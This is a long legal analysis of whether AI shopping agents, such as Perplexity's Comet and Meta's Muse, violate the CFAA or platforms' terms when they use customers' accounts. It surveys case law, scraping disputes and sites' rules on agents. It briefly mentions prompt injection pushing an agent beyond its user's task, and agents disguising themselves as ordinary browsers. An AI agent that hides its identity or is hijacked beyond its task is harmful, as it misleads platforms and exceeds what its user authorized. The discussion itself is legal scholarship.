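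Durenleau helps agents' users and providers because the court found no computer crime when a colleague logged in to someone's account at the account holder's request. But that colleague was an employee whom the company had given access to its systems. The company in Nosal had revoked the access of the people who borrowed the password. A provider that has received a cease-and-desist letter is like those people in that respect, though its purpose is much closer to that of the colleague in Durenleau.

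### The argument for two permissions

Graber's bank example contains an argument for the two-permission rule:

1. The platform owns the computers that hold the account.
2. An owner may refuse to let visitors in, or tell them to leave.
3. The user can't give away the owner's right to do this.
4. So a helper whom the platform has told to leave needs the platform's permission to return, whatever the user says.

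Platforms own or control their servers, but that may not decide who can enter an account. The Cato Institute (2017) argued that Facebook's users owned their data, as Facebook itself acknowledged, and asked why their consent wasn't enough. The bank example is a fairly good answer, because the friend's ownership of the jewelry gives nobody a right to enter the bank. The ownership argument is even weaker for a shop, since the prices, reviews and product listings that an agent reads don't belong to the customer.

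A better objection is that the platform has already given the user a right to use part of its system. Reinhardt made this point by comparing the user to a houseguest. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Says That Sharing Passwords Can Violate Criminal Anti-Hacking Laws* quotes him as writing that nobody would convict a man of breaking and entering if a houseguest had invited him in, "even if the homeowner objected". The homeowner can still make the man leave, but Reinhardt's point was that the man is not a burglar. Likewise, a platform's power to remove a helper is different from a power to make the helper a criminal.

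Property owners can usually turn visitors away without giving a reason. In the bank example, excluding the friend seems obviously right because he is carrying a shotgun. The bank might have had the same right to ban him for working for a rival bank, but few people would want federal criminal law to enforce that ban. According to the Cato Institute, Facebook's case was similar, because Facebook objected to Power as a competitor and not because Power was doing harm.

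Wu also raises a practical problem. Large platforms now send agents to other sites as well as receive them. Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature, for example, makes purchases on other retailers' sites. If a platform's objection is enough to make an agent's access unlawful, each platform can put the others in breach of a federal statute by sending them a letter that objects to their agents.

Platforms have reasons besides competition to exclude agents. A shop or bank often bears some of the loss when an outsider misuses an account, and it can't inspect the software on a provider's machine. It may sensibly want to keep out a provider with a poor security record even if a customer accepts the risk. That is a good argument for letting platforms exclude some agents by some legal means, but a weaker one for using the CFAA, which applies no matter how good the platform's reason is.

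The two-permission rule depends on the claim that a user can't give away the platform's right. McKeown defended this claim in Nosal by arguing that otherwise an employee could give a password to competitors, hackers or bank robbers, and the company could do nothing about it under the CFAA. This is convincing for a workplace account, which the employee holds for the employer's purposes, but a consumer holds a shopping account for their own purposes. A customer who asks software to buy a kettle doesn't seem to be giving away the shop's rights, since they are only using software to do what the shop already allows them to do themselves. If so, the platform has already given the permission that the two-permission rule requires.

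### Kerr's agency test

Orin Kerr, a law professor whom both 2016 panels cited, proposed a rule between Reinhardt's and Graber's. In *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), he argued that a person using someone else's login is authorized only when acting as the account holder's agent, in the older legal sense.

He took the idea from physical keys. In a 1968 Oregon case, Douglas v. Humble Oil, a business owner gave an employee his house key so that the employee could feed the pets. The employee later used the key to enter for a different reason, and the court held that this was a trespass because the owner had given permission only for feeding the pets.

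Kerr applied this to an assistant he had asked to collect students' assignments from a Gmail account. In his view, she had the same right to use the account as he did because she was acting on his behalf. He contrasted her with Brian Rich, who paid an employee of one of LendingTree's customers for the customer's password and used it to get valuable financial information without paying LendingTree. Kerr treated Rich like someone who had guessed the password, because Rich was acting for himself.

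This answers McKeown's worry about employees who hand out passwords. Kerr agreed that account holders can't have an unlimited power to admit others, because the platform's decision to give one person an account would then mean nothing. In his view, they can only send someone to act in their place. Kerr also thought that terms of service forbidding shared logins should not affect authorization, but that a platform can end authorization by closing the account and telling the user.

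The test also fits agents that never see a password, because Kerr treated a login cookie as a temporary password. A provider that keeps a user's session on its own computer is therefore in much the same position as Kerr's assistant.

Whether the helper was acting for the account holder explains most of the decided cases, without a rule that the computer's owner must also give permission. Nosal's colleagues used an assistant's password to collect information for a rival business, not to do a task for the assistant. Power acted partly for its users, who had clicked a button in the hope of winning $100, but the purpose of the campaign was to bring traffic to Power. None of the cases in which the computer's owner won involved a helper that did only what the account holder had asked and had no other purpose for using the account, such as an AI agent that buys a kettle for its user and then stops.

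That would be a good way to distinguish Power Ventures, but a trial judge in the Ninth Circuit is probably not free to use it. Graber said that users' permission was not enough after the letter. Her reasoning did not depend on Power's motives, so it applies equally to a company that does only what its users ask. Adopting Kerr's test in the Ninth Circuit would probably take a larger panel of that court or the Supreme Court.

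In June 2026, Kerr (2026) repeated in *AI Agents and the CFAA* that the agency test was the right one for shared logins, this time with Amazon and Perplexity in mind, but he did not say which side it favored. In the text that Reason published, he also doubted whether a login used mainly to track customers, target advertisements or calculate shipping always creates the sort of gate that the Supreme Court had in mind. Many shopping sites ask customers to log in for those reasons, whereas earlier cases assumed that a login protects something private, such as messages or a police database.

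The kettle errand crosses this line partway through. The agent can compare kettles on pages that look much the same to every visitor, but to check the user's past orders or pay with a saved card, it has to enter pages that are private by any definition. A court that took up Kerr's question might therefore find that the shop's refusal matters only for some steps.

### Software as an instrument of the person who uses it

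Kerr wrote about a human assistant, and courts can't simply put an AI agent in her place, because a computer program can't be an agent under agency law. In a passage Wu quotes, the *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A program has no legal capacity to hold rights or owe duties, so nobody can give it authority, and it can't exceed its authority or betray anyone.

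Smith's description of Comet's Assistant as a tool fits this rule, but the rule still doesn't settle whether the user or the provider is using the program. If the user is, no helper has entered the account and the user needs no permission to delegate. If the provider is, the court has to ask whether the provider was acting for the user.

A provider may not fully meet Kerr's test. A legal agent agrees to act for another person, under that person's control, and owes them loyalty. Kerr's assistant plainly met these conditions, but a software company that sells the same product to millions of people has usually not promised to put each customer's interests ahead of its own. A court could therefore hold that the provider is not the user's agent and needs the platform's permission. It could instead apply only the part of agency law that concerns the limits of the task an agent is given. Wu takes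 this approach in proposing a presumption that providers inherit their users' authorization.

Agency law lets a helper do what the principal asked and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. If the user asks for a replacement kettle, looking up the old one in the order history is probably incidental. If the provider copies the prices it sees along the way into a database it sells to other shops, it has stopped working for the user, like the employee who went back to the house without feeding the pets. A platform would have trouble proving the purpose from its own records, which show the agent's requests but not the instruction behind them.

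A prompt injection attack fits neither description, because it makes the agent go beyond the user's task, but not for the provider's benefit. The provider's defense would then rest on intent. Kerr argued that prosecutors must show that the defendant knew, or hoped for, the facts that made the access unauthorized, and a provider normally doesn't know those facts when an outsider has tricked its software.

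### Whether the user commits an offense

The August ruling treats the user as the person who enters, so users would be poorly served if the shop's terms then made an errand a crime.

Under current law, a user who sends an agent into their own open account does not commit a CFAA offense merely because the terms forbid agents. The Ninth Circuit has held since 2012 that breaking a website's terms is not enough, and it repeated the point in Power Ventures. The Supreme Court reasoned along similar lines in Van Buren, warning that a broader reading would criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". The user has a valid login and is entitled to see everything in the account, but the shop objects to how they access it.

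The user's position gets worse if the shop acts against the user personally. Someone who keeps using an account after the shop has closed it and told them so no longer has authorization under Brekka or Kerr's test. The effect of a notice that doesn't close the account is less clear. Amazon's notice to people using Meta's Muse, for example, says that the agent is unwelcome but doesn't tell the user to stay out, so it looks more like a complaint about a breach of terms. A clause that cancels a customer's permission automatically would raise the question that Graber left open. A court would have good reason to be skeptical of such a clause, since otherwise any shop could make breaching its terms a crime by adding a sentence.

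The user could also be liable for helping someone else. The prosecutions that Smith feared would be for conspiracy or for aiding and abetting, and the law on accomplices makes that risk more than theoretical. Nosal's convictions were for helping others commit the offense, and the jury could treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge. McKeown also cited United States v. Willis, in which another appeals court upheld the conviction of an employee who had given login details for a financial information website to someone who used the site for identity theft.

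Someone who uses an agent to buy a kettle is in a very different position from Willis, and is protected mainly by the knowledge requirement. To be an accomplice, the user must know that the provider is entering without authorization and intend to help it do so. Most customers have never heard of the cease-and-desist letter that a platform sent to a provider. A user who has read an on-screen notice that the shop has barred the agent, and sends it back in, has a weaker defense.

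The risk that a user will be liable for assisting an unlawful entry is greatest with cloud agents. With a local agent like Comet, the provider does not enter the account, so the user has no entry to assist. If a court finds that a cloud provider entered the account itself, and applies Power Ventures, the entry will be unlawful and the user will have made it possible. The two-permission rule therefore puts customers at risk when they use the products that the August ruling does not protect. This is the strongest reason to prefer Kerr's test, under which an agent that does only what the user asked commits no offense that the user could assist.

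The Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring most such cases. Under its May 2022 charging policy, they should not charge a person with access "without authorization" unless nobody with the power to grant access had done so and the person knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. When it announced the policy, the department said that breaking an access restriction in a site's terms of service does not justify federal charges on its own. But prosecutors may treat a clear written cease-and-desist letter as ending a person's authorization if the person received and understood it.

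The policy makes it very unlikely that anyone will face federal charges for having an agent make an ordinary purchase. It protects providers less, and they are the usual recipients of such letters. It also does not settle the central dispute, because prosecutors still have to decide whether a user has the power to grant access. The department can change the policy, which does not bind state prosecutors or companies that bring civil suits under the CFAA.

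The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argued that holding Perplexity liable would expose journalists and researchers to civil and criminal penalties, because they use similar software to study how platforms treat users. They face more risk than shoppers, since a platform has a stronger motive to send a personal letter to a critic than to a customer.

Ordinary users are more likely to lose their accounts than to be prosecuted. *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Amazon at first suspended some customers' accounts, then reversed course. It suggests that action against customers may be a more appropriate legal remedy than action against Perplexity, because Amazon's rules on agents are addressed to customers.

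## Public pages and logged-in accounts: what the scraping cases decide

Scraping is using software to collect data from web pages. Companies have been suing scrapers for more than twenty years, so most court decisions about software that visits a site against the owner's wishes are scraping decisions. Lawyers now cite these decisions in disputes about agents. In Amazon v. Perplexity, McSherry and colleagues argued that the trial judge should have followed a scraping case, hiQ v. LinkedIn, instead of Power Ventures.

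Scraping cases are only partly comparable to cases about agents, because a scraper gathers many people's data for its own business, while an agent uses one person's account for that person. The agent has the advantage that its user has a right to be in the account. But when it logs in, it loses a scraper's best defense, which is that anyone could open the page.

### hiQ v. LinkedIn: public profiles

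hiQ Labs used bots to copy names, job titles, work histories and skills from public LinkedIn profiles. It sold employers analyses of the data, one of which flagged employees whom another company might recruit. LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter in May 2017, and hiQ sued to keep its access. The trial judge ordered LinkedIn to stop blocking hiQ from public profiles during the case. The Ninth Circuit upheld that order in 2019, and did so again in 2022 after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of Van Buren.

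LinkedIn argued that all copying after the letter was "without authorization". Berzon (2022), in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation*, rejected this argument by dividing computers into those open to the public, those that require permission the visitor has, and those that require permission the visitor lacks. On her reading, the CFAA's phrase "without authorization" does not apply to a computer that anyone may use. She reasoned that if a site that lets everyone in turns one visitor away, people would ordinarily call that a ban, not a lack of authorization. Power Ventures was different because Facebook's users had to log in.

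This holding is tentative. hiQ faced going out of business, so it only had to raise "serious questions" about the law, and Berzon wrote that visiting public pages is "likely" lawful under the CFAA. Its reasoning still helps providers of cloud agents. hiQ's own software contacted LinkedIn's servers, and the court had no doubt that this was access. A provider that cannot argue, as Perplexity did, that only the user accessed the site can still use hiQ's defense for pages that need no login.

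hiQ eventually lost the wider dispute. It had accepted LinkedIn's User Agreement, which forbids bots. Proskauer (2022), a law firm, reports that the trial judge found hiQ in breach, both for its scraping and for using contractors who logged in to LinkedIn. One defense remained, because LinkedIn employees had attended hiQ's conferences and heard about its business model. According to Orrick (2022), the firm that represented LinkedIn, the judge saw a real dispute about whether LinkedIn had waived its right to enforce the agreement.

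The parties settled before anyone resolved that. In LinkedIn and hiQ Labs' *Stipulation and Proposed Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022), hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on automated collection, "whether logged in to a LinkedIn account or not". It also conceded that LinkedIn could establish liability under the CFAA, partly because hiQ had used fake accounts. ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) explains that these concessions set no precedent because the parties agreed to them without a court deciding the issues. The 2022 appellate ruling is therefore still the Ninth Circuit's leading statement on public pages, even though hiQ, which won it, had to delete its data and code.

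### The Bright Data cases: can terms protect public pages?

LinkedIn's success on its contract claim raised the question of whether a platform's terms can keep software off pages that the CFAA leaves open. In 2024, two trial judges in northern California limited platforms' power to do this, both in cases against Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects and sells public web data.

Meta sued Bright Data for breach of contract. Bright Data had held Facebook and Instagram accounts and so had accepted terms that ban automated collection. Judge Edward Chen ruled for Bright Data in January 2024. He read the terms as governing what people do as users of Meta's services, which did not include scraping public pages while logged off. Meta also lacked adequate evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Meta dropped the case the following month.

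X, formerly Twitter, also sued Bright Data for scraping and selling public posts. Judge William Alsup dismissed X's complaint in May 2024, mainly because of copyright preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides conflicting state-law claims. The people who write posts own the copyright in them, and X has only a license. If X could use contract law to stop others from copying the posts, it would in effect hold a private copyright in other people's work. X's claims about the use of its servers failed because it had not alleged any real harm to them. Alsup allowed X to seek permission to file a revised complaint.

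Neither ruling binds other judges, and Chen's depends on the wording of Meta's terms, so another platform could avoid the same result by drafting its terms more broadly. Alsup's reasoning would help an agent that copies product reviews, since customers write those. It would do little for an agent that logs in and buys a kettle, because a rule about who may operate an account doesn't regulate copying.

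### BrandTotal: software that users chose to install

The software in the BrandTotal case is closer to a local agent, because users installed it themselves. BrandTotal rewarded people for adding a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw on Facebook and other sites, and it sold its analysis of them to advertisers. The Ninth Circuit relied on the trial judge's ruling about access when it decided Perplexity's appeal in August.

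BrandTotal's users had all agreed to install its extension, but the company was gathering many people's data for its own business, and their consent did not win it the case overall. *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say* describes the outcome as a victory for Meta, similar to LinkedIn's over hiQ. The access ruling is useful to providers, but it did not make BrandTotal's business permissible under Meta's terms.

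### Ryanair v. Booking.com: software that buys tickets

Ryanair's case against Booking.com is the closest of these disputes to an AI agent shopping for a user, because the software bought something that a customer had asked for. Booking.com sold Ryanair flights on its own site and used a vendor, Etraveli, to book them on Ryanair's site. Ryanair sent cease-and-desist letters and ran a program called Shield to block bots. In 2020 it sued Booking.com and four related companies in Delaware under the CFAA.

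In *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com B.V.* (U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, 2025), Judge William Bryson recounts two rulings he made before trial. First, because anyone could open nearly all of Ryanair's site, using those pages was not "without authorization", even after the letters. Second, a company could be liable if it received a letter and then entered the final payment page, the one page that required a myRyanair account.

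Ryanair nevertheless lost its claim under section 1030(a)(2), the provision that Amazon uses against Perplexity, because the payment page held only information that the customer had typed in. An agent in an Amazon account is in a weaker position, since the account shows past orders, saved addresses and the last digits of cards. But an agent that pays through a shop's guest checkout might see only what the user supplied.

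Other CFAA claims, for fraud and damage, went to a jury in July 2024. JD Supra describes the trial as apparently the first in which a jury decided a civil CFAA claim. The jury found for Ryanair and awarded $5,000. It held Booking.com responsible for what Etraveli did because Booking.com had directed, encouraged or induced it. On that theory, a provider could not avoid liability by hiring another company to run its cloud browsers.

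Bryson overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved $5,000 in loss. Ryanair appealed, but in August 2025 it made a deal that let Booking's parent company sell Ryanair tickets on its sites. Travel Extra reports that the companies agreed to end the appeal and that Bryson's ruling remains in effect, so no appeals court has reviewed it. Corry (2026) reports in *Ryanair wins jurisdictional case against Edreams in High Court* that by July 2026 Booking.com had direct access to Ryanair's fares, while Ryanair was still pursuing another travel agent, eDreams, in Ireland.

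### What counts as loss

Under the CFAA, loss means the reasonable costs that a victim bears, such as what it spends on dealing with the offense, assessing the damage and restoring data or systems. Lost revenue and other consequential costs count only if they result from an interruption of service. In Van Buren, the Supreme Court said the definition focuses on technological harms, such as corrupted files.

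Bryson had to apply this to a company whose main expense was keeping bots out. He told the jury that the cost of a response can count even if no technological harm has occurred, if the response is directed at such harm. This includes the cost of blocking an impending unauthorized entry or investigating how an intruder got in, but not of investigating how the intruder made money from it. The plaintiff must bear the cost itself and show that the defendant caused it.

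Ryanair claimed about $177,000 for the year from March 2022:

| Cost | Claimed | Proved | Why the rest failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online identity checks | $9,912 | $0 | Ryanair charged customers for the checks |
| Customer service staff | $112,000 | $0 | No evidence of how much work came from Booking.com's incorrect data |
| Hosting Shield | $5,361.67 | $2,457.72 | No cost figures for half of the year |
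| Fees to its reservation system | $49,234 | $0 | Ryanair paid the same fee however a customer booked |

Ryanair proved hosting costs of $109,719.68 for six months. Its witnesses attributed 80% of that to protecting the part of the site behind the login, and 2.8% of travel agents' bookings to Booking.com. Multiplying the three numbers gives the Shield figure of $2,457.72. Bryson refused to estimate the costs for the missing months, and noted that even with an estimate the total would have been about $4,850, still short of the threshold.

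### Could blocking an agent cost a shop $5,000?

A shop can estimate its loss from an agent the same way, by multiplying its yearly spending on blocking by the share that protects logged-in pages, and then by the provider's share of the unwanted traffic. At Ryanair's percentages, it would need to spend about $223,000 a year to reach the $5,000 loss threshold. A small shop that spends $12,000, half of it to protect accounts, would lose $600 if one provider accounted for a tenth of the traffic. A large platform that spends $4 million, half of it to protect accounts, would lose $20,000 even if the provider accounted for only 1%.

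The shop can meet the loss threshold more easily with staff time, because it doesn't have to divide that time among all the bots it blocks. If three engineers each spend 30 hours on one provider's agent at $90 an hour, the shop has spent $8,100. Facebook met the threshold in Power Ventures largely with this kind of evidence. Engineering work on a barrier like the one Amazon says it put up against Comet would probably count under Bryson's instruction.

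A large platform that keeps good records should therefore be able to reach $5,000. Ryanair's problem was mostly its records, as its chief technology officer had "no idea" what share of customer complaints concerned Booking.com. But a platform can't count advertising revenue lost because an agent ignores the ads, since that is a commercial harm without any interruption of service. It also has to show that the agent's entry was unauthorized, because otherwise there is no offense to respond to. For this reason, money spent on keeping agents away from open product pages usually won't count.

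A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping* (2025), objects that Bryson's standard lets a company create the harm it sues over. This is a serious criticism, because a shop could block a harmless agent, spend $5,000 doing so, and then claim that expense as its loss. Berzon hinted at a stricter approach when she remarked that LinkedIn had alleged no technological harm from hiQ's scraping, although LinkedIn ran several systems to detect and block scrapers. If the Ninth Circuit turned that remark into a rule, platforms would need evidence that an agent had damaged something or put it at risk.

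Whether Amazon has met the threshold is still undecided (ZwillGen, *Web Scraping Digest*, 2026), but its claim under California's statute doesn't depend on meeting it.

### Where the line falls

The cases support deciding authorization page by page. If anyone can open a page without an account, visiting it is probably not a CFAA violation, even after the platform has objected in writing. If the page requires a login, a provider that accesses it after such an objection risks liability under Power Ventures. Bryson's ruling applied much the same approach in Delaware. The appeals court that covers Delaware has since decided Durenleau, in which an employee shared her login from home, and that decision may make judges there more cautious about finding a violation without hacking.

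Some pages are harder to classify as public or protected because many sites give an account to anyone who fills in a form, so a login page may keep almost nobody out. Bryson still treated the myRyanair payment page as protected, because Ryanair let some people create accounts and blocked others. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press filed a brief in the appeal warning that the court's reading of the CFAA would harm data journalists. A page behind a sign-up form that accepts everyone looks more like a public page than a protected one, and a court could reasonably treat it as public until the platform closes or refuses a particular account.

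McSherry and colleagues argue that a public page does not become password-protected just because the visitor is logged in. That is right for a kettle's description and price, but less convincing for details on the same page that the shop shows only to that customer, such as a delivery address, a member discount or a reminder of a previous order. A screenshot by the agent would capture both kinds of information.

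### Four hard cases

An agent might compare kettle prices at five shops without an account, then log in to one shop to pay. Based on the cases above, a letter from that shop probably has no effect under the CFAA until the login. A provider could reduce its risk by having the agent browse only while logged off and hand over to the user at checkout. The user would lose some convenience and any members-only prices.

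Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize friends' posts from this week on a social network, and only the friends' approved contacts can see them. hiQ does not help here, because it concerned only profiles that members had made public. The friends agreed to show their posts to the user, not to a software company. If the provider deletes the posts after the agent summarizes them, this is much like the user asking someone to read the page aloud. If the provider keeps them to build a product, it is gathering many people's data for itself, as a scraper does. Liability under the CFAA depends on entry, so the statute may treat both cases alike. Privacy law therefore protects the friends better.

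Some shops show prices only to registered customers, so an agent may need to open an account to see them. An agent that registers in the user's real name, on the user's instruction, does what the user could do. Inventing a name puts the agent in a much worse legal position, because hiQ conceded liability partly because of fake accounts.

Some agents, including Meta's Muse, can pay with a single-use card number. In Ryanair's case, Booking.com's bookings often came with email addresses and card details that weren't the customer's. Bryson held that adding such data to Ryanair's database could amount to "damage" under the CFAA, partly because refunds had gone to travel agents' cards and never reached the passengers. A single-use number shouldn't cause that problem if refunds go back to the user. A provider that paid with its own card, or gave the shop an email address that nobody reads, would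 be much closer to what Booking.com did.

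## Terms of service that prohibit automated use

A platform that cannot show that a provider entered its computers can still rely on its contract with the user. In a footnote to Amazon v. Perplexity, which Goldman quotes in his comments on McCarthy's post, Smith wrote for the Ninth Circuit that the ruling "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" by contract with its users. He did not say that any particular term is enforceable, or that Amazon could enforce one against Perplexity.

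### Which platforms name AI agents

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) include a section called "Agent Terms", which has applied since at least May 30, 2025, about two months before Amazon noticed Comet in its store. Amazon defines an agent as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. This definition covers Comet and Muse, but also a password manager that fills in a login form, and perhaps the assistive software a blind customer uses to operate the site.

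Amazon allows an agent to use its store if the agent identifies itself at all times and Amazon has not asked it to stay away. The rules apply to anyone who would "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", so Amazon evidently meant them to cover providers as well as customers. Amazon set similar rules for merchants in March 2026. EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform* (2026) calls the merchant rules a ban, but its summary describes duties to self-identify, comply with a policy and stop on request.

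The general part of the Conditions is stricter. A customer's license to use the store excludes "any collection and use of any product listings, descriptions, or prices". Read literally, this means a customer who writes down a price to compare it with another shop's is in breach. The license ends automatically if the customer doesn't comply. In Power Ventures, Graber left open whether such a clause can make later access unauthorized under the CFAA.

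eBay had long barred robots, scrapers and "other automated means" unless it gave permission. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, sets the old wording beside the new. Since February 20, 2026, the list has expressly included "buy-for-me agents", bots driven by large language models, and any process that tries to place orders without a person reviewing them. An agent that pauses for the user's approval is still an automated means, so asking for confirmation doesn't make it acceptable. eBay's permission does. EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* presumes that ChatGPT is exempt, because eBay had partnered with OpenAI to try out its Operator agent.

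American Airlines (2026) has the strictest terms. Its customers confirm that no outside AI tool is helping them, even with "otherwise legitimate bookings", unless the tool's maker can show written permission from the airline. A relative may log in with a frequent flyer's password if the member agrees, but an AI agent also needs the airline's approval. The airline refuses virtual credit cards too, which would be an obstacle for an agent that pays with a single-use number.

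Banks start from a different position because customers have long sent other people to the bank for them. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) lets a customer appoint a delegate, who enrolls separately and gets their own username and password. The customer is responsible for everything the delegate does, including transactions "you did not want or intend". An agent working in the customer's own session does not fit this arrangement well, because it uses the customer's login. U.S. Bank's *Digital Services Agreement* states that customers can usually share data with outside services without handing over their login. Open-banking rules may limit a bank's ability to refuse requests to share data this way.

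| Platform | Date of the terms | Rule | Are AI agents named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | May 30, 2025 | Agents must identify themselves and leave when Amazon asks | Yes |
| eBay | February 20, 2026 | No automated access without eBay's permission | Yes, since this version |
| American Airlines | January 1, 2026 | No outside AI tool without the airline's written permission | Yes |
| Facebook | The version in Meta's suit against Bright Data | No automated collection of data | No |
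| Wells Fargo | May 21, 2026 | Helpers enroll as delegates with their own logins | The delegate rules refer to a "person" |

A general ban on automation probably covers AI agents even if it doesn't name them. Naming them still helps the platform, because courts tend to read unclear terms against the company that wrote them, as Judge Chen did when he read Meta's terms narrowly. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's advice to retailers after the August ruling, recommends an explicit prohibition and a conspicuous way for customers to consent to it.

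### Why the terms bind the user more easily than the provider

A website's terms bind a visitor only if the visitor had fair notice of them and did something that showed agreement. In Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that a link at the bottom of the page did not bind a customer who had no actual knowledge of the terms, even though the link was close to the checkout buttons. A visitor who clicks a button beside a clear statement that clicking means agreement is usually bound.

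Someone with an account has nearly always clicked a button agreeing to the terms. Wells Fargo's customers select "I Agree", and Amazon repeats its notice at checkout. It is less certain that customers have agreed to later changes. The Ninth Circuit held in Douglas v. U.S. District Court (2007) that a company can't change a customer's contract just by posting new terms on its website. eBay emailed its users a month before its new terms took effect. Amazon reserves the right to change its Conditions at any time, and a customer who orders by hand agrees again with each purchase. A customer who now shops only through an agent may never see the checkout notice.

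The company that provides an AI agent usually hasn't clicked to accept the website's terms. American Airlines states that its terms bind anyone who facilitates access to its site, but a company cannot make a stranger party to a contract just by saying so. The provider must have agreed somehow, and there are two common ways to show that it did.

An AI agent's provider may be bound by a site's terms if it has its own account there, which is how LinkedIn held hiQ to its ban on bots. Perplexity may have the same problem. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), the letter from Amazon's lawyer, identifies the 2024 feature that placed orders through Perplexity's own Amazon accounts as "Buy with Pro" and adds that some of those accounts had Prime memberships. Whoever opened the accounts presumably accepted the version of Amazon's Conditions of Use then in force. Amazon would still have to show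 that Perplexity's promises remained binding after the feature ended and covered what customers later did in their own accounts with Comet.

The other way is to show that the provider kept using the site after it learned of the terms. In Register.com v. Verio (2004), a federal appeals court held Verio to terms that it saw every time it queried Register.com's database, although it had never clicked to accept them. Southwest Airlines v. BoardFirst (2007) is closer to the case of an AI agent, because BoardFirst's staff logged in to Southwest's site with customers' details. They charged $5 to check a customer in early, for a better place in the boarding line. Southwest notified BoardFirst by letter that its terms barred commercial use of the site. A federal judge in Texas held that BoardFirst had accepted the terms by continuing to use the site, and ordered it to stop.

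Like an agent, BoardFirst did one task at a time for customers who had asked for it, and their consent did not protect it. But BoardFirst's own staff were using Southwest's site. The provider of a cloud agent is in a similar position, because its computers use the platform after the warning arrives. Perplexity can answer that only its customers use Amazon. The Ninth Circuit's finding concerned the meaning of "access" in two statutes and does not control a contract claim, but the same facts would make it hard to argue that Perplexity accepted Amazon's terms by using the store. The contract claim against the provider of a local agent therefore depends heavily on accounts like the ones behind "Buy with Pro".

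### Remedies against the user

A platform's quickest remedy is to close or suspend the account. Amazon reserves the right to refuse service, close accounts and cancel orders "in its sole discretion", so it can act without going to court or proving a loss. Losing an account could hurt a customer with years of digital purchases or a subscription far more than a lawsuit over one purchase.

A platform can sue for breach, but this is rarely worth the trouble because it would have to prove what the breach cost it. If an agent buys a $40 kettle on Amazon, Amazon still makes the sale, though it might claim the value of advertising that the customer never saw. Maruccia (2026), in *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, puts Amazon's yearly advertising revenue at $68 billion, around 10% of its total revenue. On that crude average, the lost advertising would be worth about $4. American Airlines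 charges companies $500 for each booking that breaks its terms, but exempts individuals.

It is also somewhat unfair to hold customers to these promises. Amazon's customers promise that an agent will put its name in every request it sends, but they can't ensure this because the provider writes the software. They also promise not to use an agent that Amazon has asked to leave, although Amazon would normally tell the provider rather than the customer. A customer can therefore break the contract unknowingly because of someone else's decision. In comments on McCarthy's post, Goldman worries that individuals will accidentally face significant legal exposure if they have to confirm their permission to visit every service they use.

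### Remedies against the provider

If the provider has not accepted the terms, the platform can still sue it for getting customers to break theirs. In California, a claim for inducing breach of contract has five parts:

1. The platform has a valid contract with the user.
2. The provider knew about it.
3. The provider meant to cause a breach, or knew that one was substantially certain to follow.
4. The user broke the contract.
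5. The platform suffered harm as a result.

A letter to the provider largely establishes the provider's knowledge. Intent is also fairly easy to show if the provider keeps offering the shop in its product afterward. The claim suits Amazon's Agent Terms particularly well because the provider decides whether the agent identifies itself, and therefore whether the customer is in breach.

Harm is hard to prove for the same reasons as in a suit against the user, although a platform can add up the effect of many customers. It can also cite its own spending, as Kaba did with the cost of tracing and blocking Comet.

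In Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen (2020), the California Supreme Court held that interfering with a contract that can end at any time is a tort only if the defendant also did something independently wrongful. Like most online accounts, a shopping account is such a contract, because either side can close it at any time. Whether this rule applies here is arguable, because the case concerned a company persuaded to end a contract rather than break one. Under Washington law, which Amazon chose for its Conditions, the test is whether the interference had an improper purpose or used improper means. Deception could satisfy both states' tests, so a provider that disguises its agent as an ordinary browser has a weaker defense than one that is open about it.

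The platform's remaining claim is trespass to chattels, on the theory that the agent interferes with its servers. Courts first applied this claim to bots in eBay v. Bidder's Edge (2000). Bidder's Edge copied auction listings with up to about 100,000 requests a day, roughly 1.5% of those eBay received. The judge ordered the company to stop, partly because other companies might do the same and together overwhelm the site.

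The California Supreme Court narrowed the tort of trespass to chattels in Intel v. Hamidi (2003). A former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel staff. The court ruled for him because the messages had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired their operation. It did not count the time staff spent reading the emails, or Intel's efforts to block them, as harm to the computers. The cost of responding to an intruder can help prove loss under the CFAA, but it does little to prove a trespass.

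An agent that buys a kettle loads about as many pages as a person would, so a platform will struggle to show any effect on its servers unless it can show traffic on a much larger scale. With a local agent, the platform will also face the question of who interfered with its servers, because the requests come from the customer's device. Trespass looks like the weakest of the platform's claims against a provider whose agent only carries out individual tasks for customers. It fits a provider whose software sends a site a very large number of requests to collect prices.

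### The dispute over Muse

Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from its Muse AI assistant. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of September 20, 2026. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported the block that night and described it as part of a larger fight over who controls the customer relationship when AI agents buy things.

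The notice that Muse's users saw relied on the contract, describing the Conditions of Use as terms "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin reports Amazon's objections that Muse does not identify itself and that Meta never told Amazon the agent would shop there. Amazon also accuses Muse of storing customers' credentials, scraping account data and showing people products without Amazon's personalization based on their history. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that applications which shop for customers at other companies' stores should "operate openly" and accept a company's decision not to take part. She compared them to food delivery apps and online travel agencies.

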